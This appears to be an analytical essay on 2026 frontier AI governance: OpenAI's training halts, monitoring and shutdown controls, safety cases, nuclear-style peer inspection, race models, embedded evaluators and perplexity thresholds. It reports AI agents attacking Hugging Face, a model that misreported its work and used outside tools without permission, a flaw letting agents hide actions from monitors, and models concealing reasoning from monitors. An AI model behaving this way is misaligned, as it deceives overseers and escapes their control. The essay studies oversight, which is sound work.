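On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

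### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the September halt. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

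The model's failures appeared in internal tests before it reached the public, so this decision is a better example of prevention than the August and September halts. It was probably also easier to make, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI still had a new product to sell. The company also hoped to train later models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Shelving a product that customers would dislike is a smaller sacrifice than shelving one they would buy.

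### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI introduced a rule for urgent alerts. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

Unlike the NRC's approach at Davis-Besse, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because uncertainty then leads to a pause instead of further delay in pausing.

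However, agents can do a great deal in half an hour. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Even 20,000 actions over three days would average almost 300 an hour. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If both steps take the full time, an hour passes before anyone pauses the work.

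The rule also depends on how many alerts are false. Suppose staff receive 100 urgent alerts a month and only one is real. After dismissing dozens correctly, they may dismiss the real one out of habit, especially if each pause delays a colleague's training run. OpenAI could check for this by sending occasional test alerts that resemble real ones and counting how many its staff dismiss.

By November OpenAI had automated part of the response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI had also built a shutdown system called Control Room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so research teams do not each have to provide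 their own means of shutdown. Supervisors at Buncefield had no such control over two of their three pipelines.

A limit on the probability of failure per demand suits a shutdown control like this. If OpenAI ran 300 realistic drills and the control worked every time, the rule of three would support a failure probability below 1 in 100 per demand. If it ran 3,000 without a failure, the rule would support one below 1 in 1,000. Automation would make this many drills practical. Even a perfect control would help only after a monitor or a person had decided to use it.

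Stopping is harder after OpenAI starts using a model internally, because staff may then give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring than on isolation.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

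According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case has to explain how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. A colleague other than the safety case's author then writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to respond to the report.

Senior leaders review the result, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This is a significant change from the Preparedness Framework, under which leaders could overrule the safety group.

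A training run is suspended automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This covers a gap in the August rule, which depends on someone being there to respond. The developer also needs a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a problem such as a newly discovered software flaw undermines the safety case. After a serious incident, it has to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

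The dissenting report requires someone to ask how likely the main argument is to be wrong, a step that Ord and colleagues found missing from many safety reports. But if the report contains no numbers, that person could describe doubts as minor even when they are large enough to outweigh the safety case's own estimate of the risk.

The three vetoes are less independent than they look, because all three reviewers read the same safety case and work for the same company. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of stopping a run that should be stopped, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But they could all miss the same flaw, in which case the second and third vetoes would add no protection.

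The reviewers also have different incentives from those in the worked example, where extra time needs approval from someone whose pay does not depend on the schedule. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the senior managers in charge of training, such as the head of research, would be accountable for the safety case and incident response, and that this would count in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it may also make them reluctant to declare an incident. The head of research would also be reviewing work that their own department wants to finish.

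The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, although the agents' habit of leaving messages began in training. OpenAI's monitoring rule from August covers such evaluations, but a safety case limited to training could omit the stage at which the accident occurs.

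Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They discuss a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case. OpenAI's dissenting report partly addresses both worries, provided the dissenter has enough time and access to find problems. Feakins and colleagues also describe setting an acceptable level of risk as a normal part of the risk assessment behind a safety case, but OpenAI has not published such a level.

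OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice in September. Its account of 18 November described safety cases as part of its process and accepted that its stricter requirements for evidence would slow releases. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company had signed agreements two days earlier with four outside assessors, whose first reviews would complement the safety cases.

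### Stopping and resuming without a number

The halts weaken the claim that a developer in a race cannot stop. OpenAI's two-week pause and 11-day halt add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and Anthropic's six-week delay is about 12%. But all three were partial and short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between its August and September halts, so customers still got a new product. None of them shows what a developer would do if safety required a year-long stop, or if it had no recent model to sell.

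OpenAI's most extensive halts followed incidents, but the Astra restrictions and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results. Anthropic denies that an incident prompted its six-week delay. Capability thresholds and alignment tests can therefore stop work before harm occurs. They did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the relevant warnings came from a training run of a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

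In its August announcement and its account of the attack, OpenAI neither estimated the probability of harm nor set a limit on it. Its published conditions for resuming, such as "more evidence of alignment", also depended on judgement. OpenAI could defend this by arguing that any probability of catastrophe would have been a guess, and that a guess made during an expensive halt would probably have been low. After Davis-Besse, the NRC also preferred to leave unusual shutdown decisions to its senior managers.

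OpenAI could have set numeric conditions for resuming training without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. For example, it could have required a certain number of consecutive escape attempts to fail, or capped the share of test alerts that its monitors could miss. It would have had to fix the number of attempts before seeing the results, so that it could not stop testing as soon as they looked good.

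OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each case involved an intrusion and all happened within a year, the total would be 100 times the worked example's tier 1 limit. To keep the chance of a tier 2 disaster at 10^-4 per year, no more than one intrusion in a million could then lead to such a disaster, instead of one in 10,000. Some cases may have been too minor to count as intrusions, but even a rough count would have shown that containment was failing often.

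The evidence that OpenAI relied on may also become harder to interpret. Business Standard reported on 26 November, citing Axios, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If a model can mislead its monitors, a long period without alerts is weaker evidence that resuming training is safe. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their companies should train more capable models before better safety methods existed.

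OpenAI says it accepted the competitive disadvantage of the September halt without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company now cites that disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic cited the same problem in February to justify withdrawing its pledge.

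## Enforcement among competitors, from nuclear operators to AI developers

American nuclear operators learned in 1979 that one company's accident could ruin the business for all of them. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the Three Mile Island accident, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. The operators responded by inspecting one another. Several AI executives now want something similar, but their companies compete in a way that electric utilities in 1979 did not.

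### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident. Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site, watching people work and looking for weaknesses. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose businesses are also at risk if that plant has an accident.

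A poor rating also costs money. The operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires membership of the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Since the operators own the insurer, they all pay for one member's accident. Federal law also makes every operator contribute to the public's losses from a serious accident at any plant, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

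The institute cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how much the institute depended on the NRC. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had complained to the owner's managers for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and this peer pressure soon led the company's two most senior executives to leave.

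Secrecy helps staff be candid with inspectors, but keeps the public from judging whether the inspections work. A public interest group sued to obtain safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if it became public.

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor per year to fewer than one. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the institute caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience,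 and every operator joined the institute, leaving no non-members for comparison. The institute was also inspecting American plants throughout the years when acid was eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

### Why the comparison with AI is limited

In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices. A utility that shut down a reactor had to buy expensive electricity elsewhere, but its customers couldn't switch to another utility. Operators could also lend one another their best engineers without giving up a competitive advantage. An AI developer that stops work can lose customers, investors and staff to a rival within months, and Victor expects few AI companies to lend key employees or risk exposing their trade secrets.

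From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the rest and found no sign that safety had got worse. This is some evidence that competition and peer inspection can coexist. But a power company doesn't win the market by being first with a better product, and the NRC could still close any of these plants.

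Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the American government no longer poses a credible threat of intervention. Companies in finance, aviation and biotechnology regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will impose stricter rules if they don't. AI is also harder for inspectors to track than nuclear technology because, as Bhardwaj points out, algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material and a model's weights are easier to hide than a reactor.

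### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose a company has exceeded a risk limit and can either stop or carry on. If it cares only about money, it will stop when

chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from carrying on

The European Union could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Assume that releasing a model a month earlier brings the company an extra €200 million in profit.

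| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected fine | Delay that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €600 million | 3 months |
| 50% | €300 million | About 6 weeks |
| 10% | €60 million | 9 days |

For a six-week delay, the length of Anthropic's recent postponement, the fine alone would therefore make waiting worthwhile only if the company saw at least about an even chance of paying the maximum. The €200 million is an assumption. If an early release won customers who stayed for years, the gain would be larger and the fine would deter even less.

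The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is stronger. If European customers of that model provided a quarter of the company's turnover, losing them for a year would cost it €5 billion in sales.

An accident would also hurt the company itself. If the company is worth €500 billion and carrying on adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that bankrupts it, its owners' expected loss is €500 million, almost as much as the maximum fine. But they can't lose more than the company is worth. If the disaster caused €5 trillion in damage, the expected harm to everyone would be €5 billion, ten times what the owners would take into account.

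This is a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. InfoCom reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with new safety laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a simple model of competitive pressure in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

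The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. At 0.5, it values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If no team knows how able any team is, including itself, each will choose

safety = range of ability ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

up to a maximum of 1. The range of ability measures how much the teams' abilities can differ, compared with the speed a team loses by going from no safety to complete safety. The following figures use a range of 1.

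| Teams | Enmity | Level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

In these cases, more teams and greater enmity both make the race more dangerous. Less obviously, knowing more about one's rivals can also increase the danger. If both teams in the first row know exactly how able each team is, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The average gap in ability is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

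*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies this result. It finds that teams cut back on safety when they learn that their rivals are close, but can put more into safety when they learn that their rivals are far apart from them. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Whether AI companies should publish how capable their models are therefore depends partly on how close the race is and how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

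The model also helps explain why racing companies might ask for rules. If both teams in the first row had to choose complete safety, they would lose the same amount of speed, so each would still have a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.82 would raise its chance of winning to 67% and the overall chance of disaster to about 12%. After allowing for the disasters it might cause, the team would gain about 4.4% of the value of winning. The penalty needed to deter it would have to be larger than that gain if an inspector were certain to catch it, and would be 44% of the value of winning if the inspector had a 10% chance of catching it.

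Real companies don't set their safety level once and then wait for a single winner, but people in the industry describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

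### Whether halting only helps a rival

Companies often argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take their place. Suppose two developers each pose an independent 10^-3 annual risk of catastrophe, about 2 × 10^-3 in total. If one halts, the total falls to 10^-3 unless the other's risk increases, and that risk would have to double to cancel the reduction.

That could happen if it took over all of the halted developer's customers, staff and computing power and used them in an equally dangerous way. In a short halt, most of these would stay with the halted developer. It would still own or rent its chips, and few business customers would rebuild their software around another model because of an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September. In a halt of several years, investors and researchers would have time to move.

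The argument is stronger when the rival is more reckless. If the halted developer poses a risk r, a share f of its work moves to the rival, and that work is k times as risky there, the total risk changes by

r × (f × k − 1)

Halting raises the total risk only if f × k is greater than 1, where f is the fraction of the halted work that moves to the rival and k is how many times as risky that work is there. If the companies are equally careful, k is 1, so more than all of the halted work would have to move. Suppose the rival's work is three times as risky, so the two companies pose risks of 10^-3 and 3 × 10^-3. If the careful company halts and half of its work moves to the rival, the total rises from 4 × 10^-3 to 4.5 × 10^-3.

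The rival might also rush its existing work to take advantage of the halt, or take more care with it because nobody is close behind. In the race model with known abilities, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, which would favour the halt. But if a halt leaves two remaining companies nearly equal, they may race each other harder.

A temporary halt mostly postpones the halted developer's own risk, so its value depends on what people do with the time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. Such a delay doesn't require the rival to stop permanently.

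Amodei objects to a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In the formula, this amounts to claiming that f × k would be large for China. But f also depends on whether Chinese companies have enough chips to do the extra work. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres, which would let American companies be more cautious. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows for, so he considers the danger from China a weaker objection to a pause. Neither has measured how much work would move.

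### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Auditors can make a breach more likely to be discovered, but the expected penalty stays small if there is no fine. Under the accord, a company that broke its word would mainly risk its reputation. The nuclear institute, by contrast, has insurance premiums and a regulator behind its ratings. Amodei welcomed initiatives like the accord but argued, according to InfoCom, that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic had withdrawn one of its own voluntary commitments seven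 months earlier.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees. The Indian Express quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, not just the finished products. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI.

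On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz sets out the terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
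| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR proposed. A second one, on monitors, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first. It cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

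The access is useful and the four organisations are credible choices, but none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, does not mention Altman's promise.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A similar rule at Buncefield would have made it hard for inspectors to learn from supervisors that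 the gauge kept sticking.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers, reportedly over the sharing of information with outsiders. The dismissals may also discourage other employees from speaking freely. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

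OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. When evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. The public will therefore learn more from these reviews than from the nuclear institute's ratings, even though the evaluators see less than the institute's inspectors do.

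Anthropic has also let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz thinks both companies have given less access than they promised. He attributes this partly to the cost and nuisance of protecting intellectual property. Utilities that lent engineers to one another hardly had to consider this. Victor adds that Amodei's evaluators would do a similar job to the nuclear institute's inspectors but would lack the independence they need.

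In the penalty example, a 10% chance of the maximum fine can deter a breach that would save the company up to nine days. Raising that chance to 50% extends the limit to about six weeks. Evaluators could raise the chance this much if they reported breaches to someone with the power to impose the fine. Reporting only to the company's own researchers would not change the chance of a fine.

### Perplexity as a common measure

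Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring those limits partly by perplexity.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it has not seen in training, takes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results:

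log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its published scores correspond to the following typical probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
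|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small differences in perplexity scores have accompanied large differences in what models can do, and Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow the arrival of unknown abilities, but it would not hold their risk below a stated probability. He also expects models beyond the next scores to be harder to audit and better at recognising when they are being tested, so he would stop at a limit until monitoring improves.

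Perplexity remains usable when models outgrow particular tests. It also accounts for better training methods, whereas a limit on computing power would let developers do more each year with the same number of operations. But it measures only the first stage of training. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

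Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its average is 0.8. If the second splits it into 200, its average is 1.0, which makes it look about as weak as GPT-3.5. Dividing by the length of the text instead would give both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, proposes such a measure, called bits per byte.

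Companies would also need to test their models on the same text. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could make this comparison because it splits text the same way OpenAI does and OpenAI gave it access to the test data. Those data come from OpenAI's internal code, so most outsiders cannot verify the scores, and a model's skill at predicting one company's code may not reflect its other abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly be an artefact of the measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

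Text is also predictable only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is. Pachocki expects the score to improve more slowly as models approach it, while each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability. Equally spaced limits on the score would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

By the end of November, Anthropic had not published comparable scores. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may prevent it from publishing them until 14 December, when the quiet period after its IPO ends. He also points out that Anthropic told investors its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

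Pachocki concedes that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. In the original race model, that information increases the danger. But if companies use the scores to agree on a limit and others can check the scores, publishing them may reduce the danger more than the extra information increases it.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on Pachocki's idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to use perplexity and other tests to determine when a model has reached a threshold. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

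Monitoring suits a numeric criterion, such as a cap on the share of dangerous actions that monitors miss, because developers can test monitors, like shutdown controls, with realistic drills. The drills would be less informative about a model that had learned to hide its reasoning only in real use. OpenAI proposes no figure and accepts that interpreting the standards would take some judgment.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date for it. Altman and Brockman did not provide them either. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman do not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026),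 Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification by choosing fresh text, running the perplexity test themselves and comparing the result with the company's figure. Nobody has this job under OpenAI's current agreements. The evaluators would also need enough access to find undeclared models, because a developer that wanted to keep training beyond a limit would have a reason to submit an older, weaker version.

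### When an agreement to slow down is a cartel

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If two AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and neither company would face competition from the other's new model. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

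Amodei has said that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman says companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Companies can share methods for testing monitors and publish perplexity scores without restricting anyone's products or training. A joint promise not to train beyond a certain score is much closer to an agreement to restrict output, and it is also the measure that would slow the race.

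The law responds to a real danger. Bhardwaj warns that companies may invoke safety to entrench themselves, slow their rivals or avoid binding regulation. For example, a threshold that OpenAI and Anthropic could pass easily might shut out a newcomer that could not afford the required tests. The nuclear operators had less opportunity to do this because they were not competing for the same customers.

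Congress could grant an exemption for particular safety agreements, or it could have a regulator set the threshold. With a regulator, companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with their competitors, and those that refused to join could be fined. OpenAI's proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei's relies on legislation.
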